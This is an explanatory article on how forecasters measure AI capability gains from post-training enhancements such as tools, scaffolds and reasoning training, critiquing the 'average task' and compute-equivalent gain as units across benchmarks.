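# The "average task" problem in forecasts of AI capability

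## Where the "average task" comes from

The "average task" is a hypothetical task that stands for many kinds of work at once, so that a forecaster can sum up an AI system's abilities in one number. Eli Lifland, Joel Becker and Simeon Campos defined the term in 2024, in an unfinished paper on how much AI models improve after their initial training. Anyone who writes that one model is "ten times better" than another has also averaged over tasks, and the result depends on which tasks they included and how much weight they gave each one.

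A language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text, can answer questions, translate or write code. Giving it a web browser can greatly improve its answers to factual questions. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) reports a preliminary experiment in which the model Qwen3.5-9B answered 47% of a set of French trivia questions correctly on its own and 79% with a search engine. Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, went from 51% to 63% with the same tool.

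Translation is different. *Retrieve What Helps, Only When It Helps* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of a translation system that never looked anything up, always did, or did so selectively. One test used sentences with idioms and a fixed store of idiom explanations (not the open web), which ought to be about as favourable a case as translation offers. From Chinese into English, the version that never looked anything up scored 24.41 on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation's wording matches a reference, while the version that always did scored only 22.48. From English into Chinese, the two were level, at 44.44 and 44.49. The selective version looked something up for 31% of the Chinese sentences and 77% of the English ones, and scored 24.62 and 48.25. Reference material therefore helped with some sentences, at least in one direction, but always consulting it brought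 no overall gain.

On other tasks, a search tool can make a model less accurate. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) describes a small trial in which four models could search the web while estimating numerical quantities. Estimates made with search beat the same models' estimates without it in only 39.8% of comparisons, and the median error of one model, Claude Sonnet, rose by 140%.

Someone who only asks a model trivia questions and someone who only uses it to translate will correctly give different answers about how much a browser improves it.

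### Benchmarks, compute and enhancements

The French trivia set is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Benchmarks do not share a unit. Some count correct answers, others measure how well a model predicts the next word, and five points on one may reflect a bigger advance than five points on another. Researchers who want to compare gains across benchmarks therefore look for a common unit.

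The usual candidate for a common unit is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. They chose compute as their common unit because models trained with more of it tend to do better at many tasks, which makes it a fair proxy for general ability.

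Davidson and colleagues studied post-training enhancements, which are methods that improve a trained model without training a new one. They sorted these methods into tools, prompting, scaffolding, ways of choosing among several candidate answers, and better data for fine-tuning (further training on a comparatively small dataset).

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) built a text-only web browser for GPT-3 in *WebGPT*, which became a standard example. At each step the model received a written summary of the question and the current page, and replied with a command to run a search, follow a link, scroll, or quote a passage. After browsing, it wrote an answer from the passages it had quoted. An ordinary language model has not learned the format of these commands, so they collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people using the browser and fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. Davidson and colleagues estimate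 that the fine-tuning took about 0.01% of the compute used in the original training run.

Besides using a browser, the best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and submitted the one that a separate model, trained on human preferences, rated highest. Human judges preferred the result to the top-voted answer on Reddit 69% of the time. That figure reflects the combined effect of the browser and the selection of answers. It measures how often judges preferred WebGPT's explanations, so it doesn't show how well WebGPT would do at mathematics or code.

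The base model is the model before the enhancement under study, though elsewhere the phrase often means a model with no fine-tuning at all. In a study of the browser, the base model is GPT-3, while in a study of answer selection it is GPT-3 with the browser already attached. The distinction matters more now than it did in 2021 because products now often include such enhancements. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), which introduces a set of benchmarks for factual accuracy, notes that developers design most recent models to use a search tool. To measure what search adds to such a model, a researcher has to switch search off first.

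A scaffold is a program that runs a model in steps and gives it tools and memory. AutoGPT, a popular scaffold in 2023, prompted GPT-4 in a loop to break a goal into sub-tasks, put them in order, store them and carry them out. Some scaffolds let a model do things it could not do at all before, such as play Minecraft over a long session. Davidson and colleagues declined to state any gain in compute for these scaffolds because there is no score without the scaffold to compare with.

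### A draft about leaked models

Enhancements matter for risk assessment because they are cheap. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of about $50 million for the compute that trained GPT-4, which few organisations can spend. They estimate that fine-tuning usually costs less than 1% of the original training, so many more people can afford to improve an existing model than to create one.

SaferAI, an organisation that works on quantitative risk assessments of advanced AI models, had a particular version of this worry. If a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, or a thief copies it, the model itself stays the same, but anyone with a copy can add better tools and scaffolds as they come out. An assessment that tests the model only on the day of release will therefore understate what people can do with it two years later.

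In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to estimate how much post-training enhancements would improve a model. SaferAI needed to know how a model from one year, held fixed, would improve as each later year's enhancements were added to it. The paper distinguished this trend from two others that are easy to confuse with it: the ordinary progress users notice, which combines new models with new enhancements, and the progress of new models with the enhancements held fixed. It considered only methods that cost at most 10% of the original training and make the model at most 100 times as expensive to run, and conceded in a footnote that these limits were "very arbitrary".

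The three shared the paper on March 8, 2024, in an Alignment Forum post of the same title, to get feedback. A disclaimer at the top presents it as context for upcoming experiments rather than complete work, and warns of "guess-work and untidy conceptual choices". Their main conclusion was that the existing data could not support the forecast and that somebody needed to run experiments. Most of the criticisms of the paper already appear in it, so it would be unfair to read it as a confident claim.

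Forecasters would have liked to predict dangerous capability directly, but they found it hard to extrapolate. They based the forecast on compute instead and expressed each enhancement as a compute-equivalent gain (CEG), the factor by which training compute would have to grow to raise a benchmark score by the same amount. But the published gains were measured on benchmarks chosen by each method's inventors. The gain from a browser was measured on questions from Reddit and the gain from a code-testing scaffold on programming exercises, so risk assessors could not simply multiply the two.

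They defined the average task as "the hypothetical mean task that is an important input for forecasting risk levels", and adjusted the published gains towards what they thought each would be on such a task. For WebGPT, they recorded gains of more than 15 on the Reddit questions and more than 220 on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. They settled on 20 for question answering in general, then cut that to 8 for the average task, using a rough rule about how many kinds of task the browser helps with. They described these adjustments as ad hoc and attributed this to a lack of data.

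In their summary, Lifland and colleagues listed their reliance on an "ill-defined" average task among the serious limitations of the analysis, and they later repeated that it is "not well-defined". They also suspected that published gains tend to overstate the gain on typical tasks, because researchers are more likely to publish results on benchmarks where their method does unusually well. They concluded that, for any specific domain, it is better to work from benchmarks in that domain.

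They still used the average task, which is understandable. A risk assessor has to say something about a model that is about to become public, and tests of the dangerous tasks themselves may not exist yet. A typical gain on ordinary tasks is at least a starting point. It is a good one only if dangerous tasks respond to enhancements roughly as ordinary ones do, and the draft has no measurements that would settle this.

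### The problem in three steps

The problem arises because gains differ by task. *Toolformer* (2023) shows this clearly because it holds the model fixed. It gives a small language model's scores with and without access to a calculator, a calendar, a question-answering system, a Wikipedia search and a translator. With the tools, accuracy rose from 34.9% to 53.5% on statements with a missing fact, taken from a collection called T-REx, from 14.8% to 40.4% on arithmetic word problems, and from 19.8% to 20.6% on Spanish questions about an English paragraph.

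Combining these gains into one number requires weighting the tasks. The gain was 18.6 points on missing facts and 0.8 on the Spanish questions. These same two measurements give an average gain of 9.7 points if each task counts for half, 16.8 if missing facts make up nine tenths of the work, and 2.6 if they make up one tenth. Converting the gains into equivalent increases in training compute gives them a shared unit, but the weights still matter because the converted gains are just as uneven. Davidson and colleagues estimated that Toolformer was equivalent to anywhere from 1 times the training compute, which is no gain, to more than 20 times, depending on the task. They warned that an enhancement equivalent to five times the training compute on one benchmark need not be as useful overall as five times the compute.

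The weights depend on a task distribution, which is the set of tasks the number is meant to represent and the share each one carries. Nobody has specified one for the average task. It could be the work people give to AI models, the tasks that appear in research papers, or the tasks with which a stolen model could do damage. The definition mentions risk levels, which suggests the last of these, but the draft's data come from research papers. Until someone chooses a distribution, no evidence can show that WebGPT's 8 is too high or too low.

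More experiments would measure the gain on each benchmark more precisely, but they would not by themselves determine how much each benchmark should count. If an enhancement helped every task about equally, the choice of weights would hardly matter, because any set would give about the same answer. A calculator helps with some tasks far more than others. Training compute comes closer to helping all tasks equally than most enhancements do, which is part of its appeal as a unit.

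A task's label can also misdescribe what was tested. The draft's entry for Toolformer includes a gain of about 1 for "translation", in line with Davidson and colleagues, who report no significant improvement in translation. That finding comes from the test with the Spanish questions, which was also run in five other languages. The model had to answer the questions and could translate them into English first, but the test scored only the answers. A reader who gave translation a large weight because of that entry would be weighting a measurement of multilingual question answering.

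Two widely used kinds of aggregate measure require the same choice of tasks and weights. A capability index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score, and people use it to treat models with similar scores as equally capable. Aaron Scher, for example, says Qwen3-8B is probably the Qwen3 model closest to the older Qwen2.5-72B, citing their scores of 28 and 29 on the Artificial Analysis index. A time horizon, the measure associated with the research organisation METR, is the length of task a model can complete at a given rate, usually half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled human would need.

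## How a benchmark gain is converted into training compute

Suppose one enhancement adds ten points on a mathematics test and another adds ten points on a general knowledge test. If each generation of larger models gains ten points on the knowledge test but barely improves at mathematics, the first enhancement's gain would be hard to match by increasing training compute. Davidson and colleagues based the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) on this comparison.

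Their calculation has four steps:

1. Train a model with compute C and record its score, p, without the enhancement.
2. Record the score, p\*, of a model trained with the same compute and given the enhancement.
3. Estimate the compute, C′, that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p\*.
4. Divide the two: CEG = C′/C.

If a model trained with 10²³ FLOP scores 40% alone and 50% with a calculator, and models without a calculator reach 50% at 5 × 10²³ FLOP, the calculator has a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of 5. A value below 1 should mean that the change made the model worse. The definition assumes compute-optimal training, in which the developer splits the compute between a larger model and more training text to get the best score. Without that assumption, the ratio partly reflects how badly the developer trained the models.

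Step 3 is the hard step because it requires a series of models that differ only in training compute. Davidson and colleagues relied on published results rather than their own experiments. They looked for a small model with the enhancement that outscored a larger model without it, ideally where both models had the same design and training method. The larger model's training compute divided by the smaller model's is then a lower bound on the CEG.

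One example is a verifier, a model trained to judge whether a solution to a maths problem is correct. A version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) wrote 100 solutions to each problem and submitted the one the verifier rated highest. It outscored a version with 175 billion parameters and no verifier. Training the larger version took about 26 times as much compute, so the verifier's compute-equivalent gain (CEG) on that benchmark is more than 26.

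The lower bound on the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) depends on which models people happened to train. RETRO, a method that looks up passages similar to the text a model is predicting, provides two comparisons on the same collection of web text. A 172-million-parameter model with RETRO beat a 1.5-billion-parameter model without it, which implies a CEG of at least 8. A 425-million-parameter model with RETRO beat a 7.5-billion-parameter model without it, which implies at least 17. Davidson and colleagues normally kept the highest figure. This makes sense if the true CEG is the same at every model size, because the highest lower bound is then the most informative. If the CEG varies with size, this rule selects the size where the enhancement looks best.

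### The log-linear shortcut

Often no suitable pair exists, and Lifland and colleagues then used a shortcut. Assume that every time a developer multiplies training compute by R, the score rises by s points. Multiplying by R twice adds 2s points, and doing it n times adds ns. An enhancement that adds e points is therefore worth n = e/s multiplications, which gives

CEG = R^(e/s)

This relationship is called log-linear because the score follows a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of compute.

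Their example uses scores from *FireAct* (Chen, Shu and colleagues, 2023) on HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that need several steps of reasoning and looking things up. GPT-3.5 answered 22.4% of the questions correctly on its own. With ReAct, a method that prompts a model to alternate between written reasoning and actions such as web searches, it answered 31.4%, a gain of 9 points. GPT-4 on its own answered 37.2%, about 15 points more than GPT-3.5, and by outside estimates it used ten times as much training compute. The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of ReAct is therefore 10^(9/15), or about 4.

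The second example is majority voting, in which a model answers the same question many times and submits its most common answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) tested it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. Voting raised the score of Google's LaMDA model from 17.1% to 27.7%, a gain of 10.6 points. The larger PaLM-540B, trained with about 7 times as much compute, scored 56.5% without voting, which is 39.4 points above LaMDA's 17.1%. The CEG is therefore 7^(10.6/39.4), or about 1.7.

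Majority voting added more points than ReAct but has a lower CEG, because GSM8K scores rise so quickly with model size. CEG should work this way, but it covers only training compute. Wang and colleagues had the model write 40 solutions to each problem, and the CEG of 1.7 doesn't include the compute used to run it 40 times.

The benchmark gain and the compute ratio are both uncertain. Chen and colleagues used 500 questions, so each HotpotQA score has a standard error of about 2 points from sampling alone. A gain of 7 points would make the CEG 2.9, and a gain of 11 would make it 5.4. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model. The CEG would be 2.6 if GPT-4 used 5 times as much as GPT-3.5, and 6 if it used 20 times as much.

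The models also differ in ways other than compute. *ReAct* (2022), which introduced the method, compares a version of GPT-3 with PaLM-540B on HotpotQA, both using ReAct. By the estimates above, PaLM took about 8 times as much compute to train, so a slope of 15 points per tenfold increase would put it nearly 14 points ahead. But PaLM scored 29.4% and GPT-3 scored 30.8%, possibly because OpenAI had fine-tuned GPT-3 to follow instructions. Estimating s from this pair would give a negative value, making the formula useless.

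### The curve fitted to HumanEval

A straight line eventually passes 100%, which no score can do. For HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, Lifland and colleagues instead fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat close to 0% and 100% and steepest at 50%. They used 11 models, from GPT-Neo-2.7B at 6.4% to GPT-4 at 79%. The curve is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − x₀)))

where P is the score as a fraction, e is the mathematical constant 2.718, k = 1.164 and x₀ = 3.600. These values match the data when x counts powers of ten above 10²¹ FLOP, which places the 50% mark at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

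The CEG is the compute that the curve assigns to the score after the enhancement, divided by the compute it assigns to the score before. With this value of k, the CEG is almost exactly the square of the odds ratio, which is the odds P/(1 − P) after the enhancement divided by the odds before it. ReAct took GPT-3.5 from 48.1% to 56.9% on HumanEval. The odds rose from 0.93 to 1.32, a ratio of 1.42, so the CEG is about 2. Reflexion, a scaffold that has the model review its failed attempts before trying again, took the same model to 68.1%, for a CEG of about 5.

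On a sigmoid, a percentage point corresponds to more compute near the top of the scale than in the middle. Going from 45% to 55% corresponds to a factor of 2.2 in compute, and going from 85% to 95% to a factor of 11. This is reasonable, since the last few exercises are usually the hardest, but it makes the result very sensitive to the starting score. The draft lists four published HumanEval scores for GPT-4 without a scaffold: 67%, 80%, 82% and 87%. GPT-4 scored 91% with Reflexion, so the CEG of Reflexion is about 24 if the baseline is 67%, but only 2.3 if it is 87%. The fairest baseline is probably the 80% from Reflexion's own paper, which gives a CEG of 6.3.

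A better-shaped curve still doesn't account for differences between models other than training compute. The fitted sigmoid puts PaLM-540B at about 44% on HumanEval, but the model scored 26.2%. Llama 2 scored 29.9% with a third of the compute.

### When more compute barely helps

The exponent in the shortcut is e/s, so the CEG grows when the enhancement adds more points and also when compute adds fewer. Suppose ReAct's gain stays at 9 points and only the effect of compute changes:

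| Points added by ten times the compute | CEG of a 9-point gain |
|---|---|
| 15 | 4 |
| 9 | 10 |
| 5 | 63 |
| 2 | 32,000 |
| 1 | 1,000,000,000 |

The enhancement is equally useful in every row, because a user always gets 9 more correct answers per hundred questions. If a tenfold increase in training compute adds 2 points, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is 10^4.5, or about 32,000. The figure is that large almost entirely because scaling improves performance so little on this hypothetical task.

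Minerva is a version of PaLM that Google fine-tuned on cleaned scientific text. On MATH, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, Davidson and colleagues' log-linear estimate equated the gain from Minerva with majority voting to a 1,200,000-fold increase in training compute. By their paper's figures, training compute grew by a factor of about 65 from GPT-3 to GPT-4. They called some of their log-linear estimates implausibly high and suspected that PaLM's scores did not really grow log-linearly. Comparing the models directly is much safer. Minerva with 8 billion parameters beat PaLM with 540 billion, so the fine-tuning alone was worth more than a 67-fold increase in training compute.

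A very high CEG can be correct. Lifland and colleagues suggest that language models may lack some abilities, such as long-term planning or advanced mathematics, that enhancements can supply and extra training compute mostly cannot. In that case, a CEG of 32,000 would be a fair estimate of the compute needed to match the enhancement, but it would not describe the enhanced model's general ability.

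Published results probably contain more of these cases than a random sample of tasks would. Davidson and colleagues could calculate a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) only where a paper compared its method with a larger model, and a method looks best in that comparison on tasks where larger models do poorly.

### When compute cannot match the gain at all

On some benchmarks, larger models do worse, a pattern called inverse scaling. Davidson and colleagues encountered it when they re-estimated the value of chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. On Aqua, a benchmark of algebra questions, a model with 175 billion parameters scored below one with 52 billion. Their formula then gave a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of 0.05, which would mean the prompting did as much harm as removing 95% of the training compute. In fact, the prompting raised the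 larger model's accuracy by more than 10 points, and they dismissed the 0.05 as meaningless. Lifland and colleagues treat the CEG in this situation as infinite, since no amount of compute would reach the enhanced score. The estimate for the same helpful method can therefore be close to zero or infinite, depending on how one handles scores that fall as models grow.

More recent evidence suggests that the choice of baseline matters. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compares models before and after post-training, the fine-tuning that developers do after the main training run. Without post-training, models with more compute quite often scored lower than models with less. The best scores among post-trained models rose with compute much more consistently. Someone who measures an enhancement against the best post-trained models should therefore see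 scores fall as compute rises less often, though comparing two individual models can still give a misleading result.

The comparison also fails when the base model cannot attempt the task. Lifland and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical GPT-6 without internet access, which would probably do worse than GPT-4 with access at tasks that require acting online. No amount of compute can replace the connection. For agents, Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing one scaffold with another, which at least gives both systems a score.

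Lifland and colleagues consider it practically impossible for any enhancement to make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming. If so, the combined CEG of all possible enhancements to GPT-2 has a ceiling on that task, which they put below 10,000. A forecaster who extends a rising trend in CEG for a fixed model will eventually pass such a ceiling, and CEG itself doesn't show where that ceiling is.

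### The size of the model

ReAct raised GPT-3.5's score by 9 points but GPT-4's by only 4.8, from 37.2% to 42.0%. If the slope of 15 points per tenfold increase continues past GPT-4, ReAct's CEG falls from 4 to about 2. On GSM8K, majority voting helped larger models more. It added 3.2 points to a model with 20 billion parameters, 10.6 to LaMDA and 17.9 to PaLM-540B. With the slope used earlier, its CEG rises from 1.7 for LaMDA to 2.4 for PaLM. A table with one CEG per method omits this variation between models, and two cases are too few to predict whether another method's CEG will rise or fall as models improve.

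Davidson and colleagues define CEG as the extra compute a plain model needs to match an enhanced one. They point out that they could equally have defined it as the compute an enhanced model saves while matching a plain one. The two definitions agree only if the gain is the same at every scale.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) deal with this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by giving CEG a separate value at each level of compute. They studied training methods and compared models by loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text. They trained small transformers, the design behind today's language models, and small LSTMs, an older design. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target loss, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating these results to the scale of training runs in 2017 gave a factor of about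 77.

Some changes even look harmful in small models. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, trained small GPT-style models at two sizes. The changes they expected to help mainly at large scale made the smaller models worse and left the larger ones roughly level with the baseline. Other changes helped at both sizes, with a combined CEG of up to 3.5. A researcher who tested only the smaller size would have discarded the first group.

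A poorly trained baseline can inflate the estimated gain. The first estimate for chain-of-thought prompting, a CEG of about 9 on several benchmarks, used Google's PaLM models. PaLM-540B was trained on too little text for its size, so it scored lower than its compute should have allowed, and a smaller model with an enhancement could match it more easily. With newer models that were probably better trained, Davidson and colleagues found CEGs between 1.2 and 2 on seven benchmarks, excluding Aqua. Those benchmarks also involved less mathematics, so better baseline training explains only part of the drop.

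### What "more compute" means after several years

It is fairly clear what a developer would do with twice the compute over a few months, but not over several years, a problem Lifland and colleagues raised in a footnote. If "more compute" means only adding chips, the old training recipe will work less and less well at the new scale, and the CEG of any enhancement will soon become very high. If the developer may also adjust the recipe, someone has to decide which adjustments count as part of scaling and which as new inventions.

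Gundlach and colleagues show that the choice of baseline can determine whether CEG grows. They imagine a series of transformers, each trained with more compute than the last, that all use mixture-of-experts, a design that activates only part of the model for each piece of text. The CEG of these models grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at 2 when measured against ordinary transformers. LSTMs fall further behind transformers as compute increases, so using more compute is enough to raise the CEG measured against them.

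Current models of similar ability can differ widely in training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 used around a fifth of the training compute of xAI's Grok 4, released a month earlier, and performed about as well. That difference is about as large as the fivefold gain Davidson and colleagues used to illustrate CEG.

Many forecasts use "effective compute", which is actual compute multiplied by the improvement in training methods. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that effective compute grows more than tenfold a year. It warns that compute and better methods complement each other, so a forecaster cannot extrapolate the gain from one over many orders of magnitude while holding the other fixed. A CEG of several thousand involves that kind of extrapolation.

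### Where the unit works

The unit works best in controlled experiments. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) measures the damage done by training on repeated text. It fits a curve to clean runs, which have no repetition, and uses it to find how much compute a clean run would need to reach the same loss as a damaged one. The curve is L = 2.365 + 6.647 × 10⁵ × C^(−0.317), where L is the loss and C is the compute in FLOP. On this curve, a clean run of 10²⁰ FLOP reaches a loss of 2.669. A damaged run with the same compute that ends at 2.699, about 1% higher, matches a clean run with 74% of that compute, so its CEG is 0.74. Unlike the 0.05 on Aqua, this value below 1 has a clear meaning, because the comparison uses one smooth curve and one kind of model.

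Davidson and colleagues had to use much rougher published results. They concede that individual estimates are noisy, but argue that many uncertain estimates together show that cheap enhancements can improve performance as much as ten or a hundred times the training compute would. They add that researchers can test whether scaling works on a given benchmark, and correct or exclude the estimate if it doesn't. This is a reasonable defence of using training compute as a rough common unit. It is a weaker defence of any average, because pooling many estimates reduces random error but not a bias they all share.

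A large exponent, e/s, is a warning that the result depends heavily on the value chosen for s. In both of the draft's worked examples, the exponent is below 1, because the enhanced model scored between two existing models and the calculation only had to interpolate. Davidson and colleagues credited LATS, a scaffold that searches through many possible sequences of actions, with a gain of 39 points on HotpotQA. That gives 10^(39/15), or about 400, an estimate they called very uncertain because it rests on two models. If tenfold compute adds 12 points instead of 15, the estimate rises to about 1,800, and if it adds 18, the estimate falls to about 150. Over the same range, the CEG of ReAct varies only between 3 and 6.

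Lifland and colleagues reached a similar view from their own attempt. They saw some value in CEG for very local changes, but recommended that future work forecast benchmark scores directly, especially over long periods.

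## How much the same enhancement helps on different tasks

A compute-equivalent gain (CEG) measures an enhancement's effect on one benchmark. On another benchmark, the same enhancement may have a CEG hundreds of times as large, or give no gain at all. Davidson and colleagues found this with most of the methods in their 2023 survey for which they had several benchmarks. The figures below are historical, since the models are several generations old.

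| Enhancement | Smallest CEG | Larger CEGs |
|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | 1 on "translation" | over 7 on question answering; over 20 on facts, mathematics and questions about dates |
| RETRO | almost no gain on two text collections | 8 to 17 on web text; 43 on Wikipedia articles |
| Few-shot prompting | about 2 on two question-answering benchmarks | over 26 on SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests |
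| InstructGPT | no gain on many language benchmarks | over 130 on TruthfulQA and two summarisation benchmarks; over 3,900 on following instructions |
| Minerva with majority voting | over 6 on GSM8K and MMLU-STEM | over 2,000 on MATH and OCWCourses |

Few-shot prompting means putting a few solved examples before the question. InstructGPT is a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI fine-tuned on human demonstrations, then trained by reinforcement learning to give answers that people were likely to prefer.

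Some of the largest figures have specific explanations. Lifland and colleagues point out that RETRO's figure of 43 comes from Wikipedia articles that closely resembled text in its training corpus, so the model could probably look up near-copies of the passages it was predicting. The 3,900 for InstructGPT is the product of two gains, over 30 from the demonstrations and over 130 from the reinforcement learning. Both gains are based on how often human judges preferred the model's answers, which the reinforcement learning trained it to improve. Davidson and colleagues call the measure overly optimistic for that reason.

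Minerva's estimated gains vary widely within mathematics, as well as between mathematics and science. The survey's log-linear estimate was only 6 for GSM8K, an easier maths benchmark, and 1,200,000 for MATH. Weak scaling probably inflates the second figure, but a forecaster who knew only that the method "helps with maths" could have expected either number.

The gain from an enhancement also depends on the base model. Lifland and colleagues looked at OctoPack, a fine-tuning dataset built largely from recorded code changes. Its CEG on HumanEval ranged from about 4 to about 80 across the models they considered.

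The gain from majority voting on its own varied much less between tasks. In the same draft, its estimated CEG is between 1.4 and 2 on three sets of maths problems and two sets of science questions, so any reasonable average of the five numbers gives about the same answer.

### Why published gains run high

Researchers who invent a method also choose the benchmarks they test it on, and they choose ones where it should do well. This need not be dishonest, since a team that builds a calculator tool has little reason to test it on poetry. But it can make the typical gain look larger than it is. Suppose an enhancement has CEGs of 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 10 and 30 on ten benchmarks. Its median gain is 2. If its inventors publish only the best three results, readers will see a median of 10, even though every published number is correct.

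In the paper that introduced chain-of-thought prompting, for example, the CEG was about 9 on two sets of maths word problems and on a common-sense benchmark about sports, and over 67 on a task of joining letters taken from words. Gains on the other maths and common-sense benchmarks were smaller, but the survey's summary table lists the method as "over 9 on many benchmarks". The later estimates of about 1.5 come from an Anthropic paper that tested the prompting for a different purpose, to find out whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answer.

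Selection may explain the lower figure, but so may the better-trained models and the smaller share of maths. Lifland and colleagues thought it debatable which set of results was more relevant and settled on 3, which is between the two.

Davidson and colleagues did not always report a CEG for every task in a paper they surveyed. They kept the tasks they thought most representative and left out others, such as tests that a language model had graded. This may well have removed some flattering results, but it means that the figures depend on the survey's choice of tasks as well as each paper's.

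Researchers across a whole field can also favour certain tasks. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025), a study of nine models, notes that methods that use more computation on each answer are still tested mainly on mathematics. The literature therefore provides much more evidence about how these methods affect performance in mathematics than on other tasks.

### Reasoning models

The most important enhancement since the 2023 survey is probably reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to make a model work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first widely used reasoning model, o1, in 2024. In 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated how much reasoning training helped.

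The researchers fitted the same kind of sigmoid used for the HumanEval estimates to one developer's models, then compared each reasoning model with the ordinary model it was probably based on. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, o1 had a CEG of about 9 relative to GPT-4o. Estimates for MATH and for Mock AIME, a set of competition maths problems, were also on the order of 10. Comparing Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave values between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of around 10.

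But the gains differ even across these three technical benchmarks. With its largest reasoning budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a CEG four times as high on Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. OpenAI's models gained more on Mock AIME than on MATH, while Anthropic's gained more on MATH.

The tenfold figure also combines the effect of the training with the effect of longer answers, and Epoch AI attributes a roughly equal factor to each. Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes 10 to 20 times as much text when it reasons at length. Choosing which models to compare is partly guesswork, because developers rarely say which model a reasoning model started from.

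The researchers compared reasoning and non-reasoning models on every benchmark in their database that had results for both. Reasoning models did essentially no better on about 10% of the benchmarks, but scored more than 5 percentage points higher on most of the others. They seemed to gain little on GeoBench, which asks where a photograph was taken, or on a test of creative fiction. One plausible reason is that developers can automatically check a maths answer and reward the model for getting it right, which is much harder to do for a short story. But reasoning models did well on AidanBench, which tests open-ended creative answers. Several beat GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model that was known for good writing and was probably trained with more compute.

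This is good evidence that reasoning training helps with more than mathematics, but weaker evidence about tasks in general. Benchmarks tend to have clear answers that are easy to check, and Epoch AI acknowledges that reasoning models do best on such tasks. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) describes another benchmark, OptimalThinkingBench, which includes 72 domains where reasoning brings little or no benefit, such as simple factual questions. Someone who mostly asks a model for simple facts would see much less improvement than Epoch's database suggests.

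### The same model with reasoning on and off

Many newer models let users switch extended reasoning on or off, so researchers can compare the same model with and without it. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) made this comparison with models that judge other models' answers. On reasoning problems, both modes were right in 79.9% of cases, only the reasoning mode was right in another 16.6%, and only the ordinary mode was right in 1.7%. Reasoning thus raised accuracy from 81.6% to 96.5%. On ordinary chat, both modes were right in 93.4% of cases, so reasoning could have added at most 6.6 points.

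Results also differ within a single kind of work. *Task Complexity Matters* (2026) made 42 comparisons on sentiment analysis, the task of identifying the feeling or opinion in a text. Reasoning improved the recognition of fine-grained emotions in 12 of 14 comparisons. On simpler tasks, such as classifying Amazon reviews, it worsened results in 36% to 57% of comparisons.

In *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on the individual characters of a text, reasoning sometimes lowered scores. With one solved example in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.90 without reasoning and 0.82 with it. Gemma4-31B scored almost the same either way on four tasks, but its scores on them were already nearly perfect, so it had hardly any room to improve.

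How much an enhancement helps may depend more on a task's difficulty than on its subject. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) compared reasoning and ordinary versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a DeepSeek model on puzzles that could be made harder step by step. On easy puzzles, the ordinary versions did as well or better. The reasoning versions did better at medium difficulty, and both kinds failed at high difficulty. A benchmark made from one of these puzzles could therefore show no gain or a large one, depending on which difficulty levels it included. Newer models would probably start to fail at a higher difficulty, so the same benchmark could also show a different gain for each generation of models.

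Some apparent effects of an enhancement disappear when the same model is tested with and without it. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) examined "warm restraint", a quality of a model's behaviour when it offers emotional support. Reasoning models scored 1.9 to 2.7 points lower than separately trained chat models. But switching reasoning on in 11 models raised the score by an average of 0.17 points (95% confidence interval −0.17 to 0.57). Three of the 11 improved significantly and none got significantly worse. The reasoning models' lower scores in the first comparison therefore probably came from other differences between the models.

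Researchers can also vary how much text a model may produce while it works. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) finds that larger budgets bring substantial gains, but that the size of the gains varies sharply between benchmarks. A task that showed only a small gain in these tests might benefit more from the extra computation with a different scaffold or set of tools.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) offers two rules of thumb that fit most of these results. Extra computation per answer helps most on tasks that people solve by methodical reasoning, and on tasks that take people a long time. Users can therefore use 1,000 times the usual amount on a hard maths problem and the usual amount on everything else. They have no such choice with training compute, because a larger model costs more to run on every task. The average benefit of reasoning thus depends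 partly on how well people choose when to use it.

### Teams of agents

Scaffolds also help some tasks far more than others. Lifland and colleagues put the CEG of the LATS scaffold at about 20 on HumanEval, compared with the estimate of 400 on HotpotQA. They suspected that scaffolds help unusually much on HotpotQA because its questions take several steps to answer.

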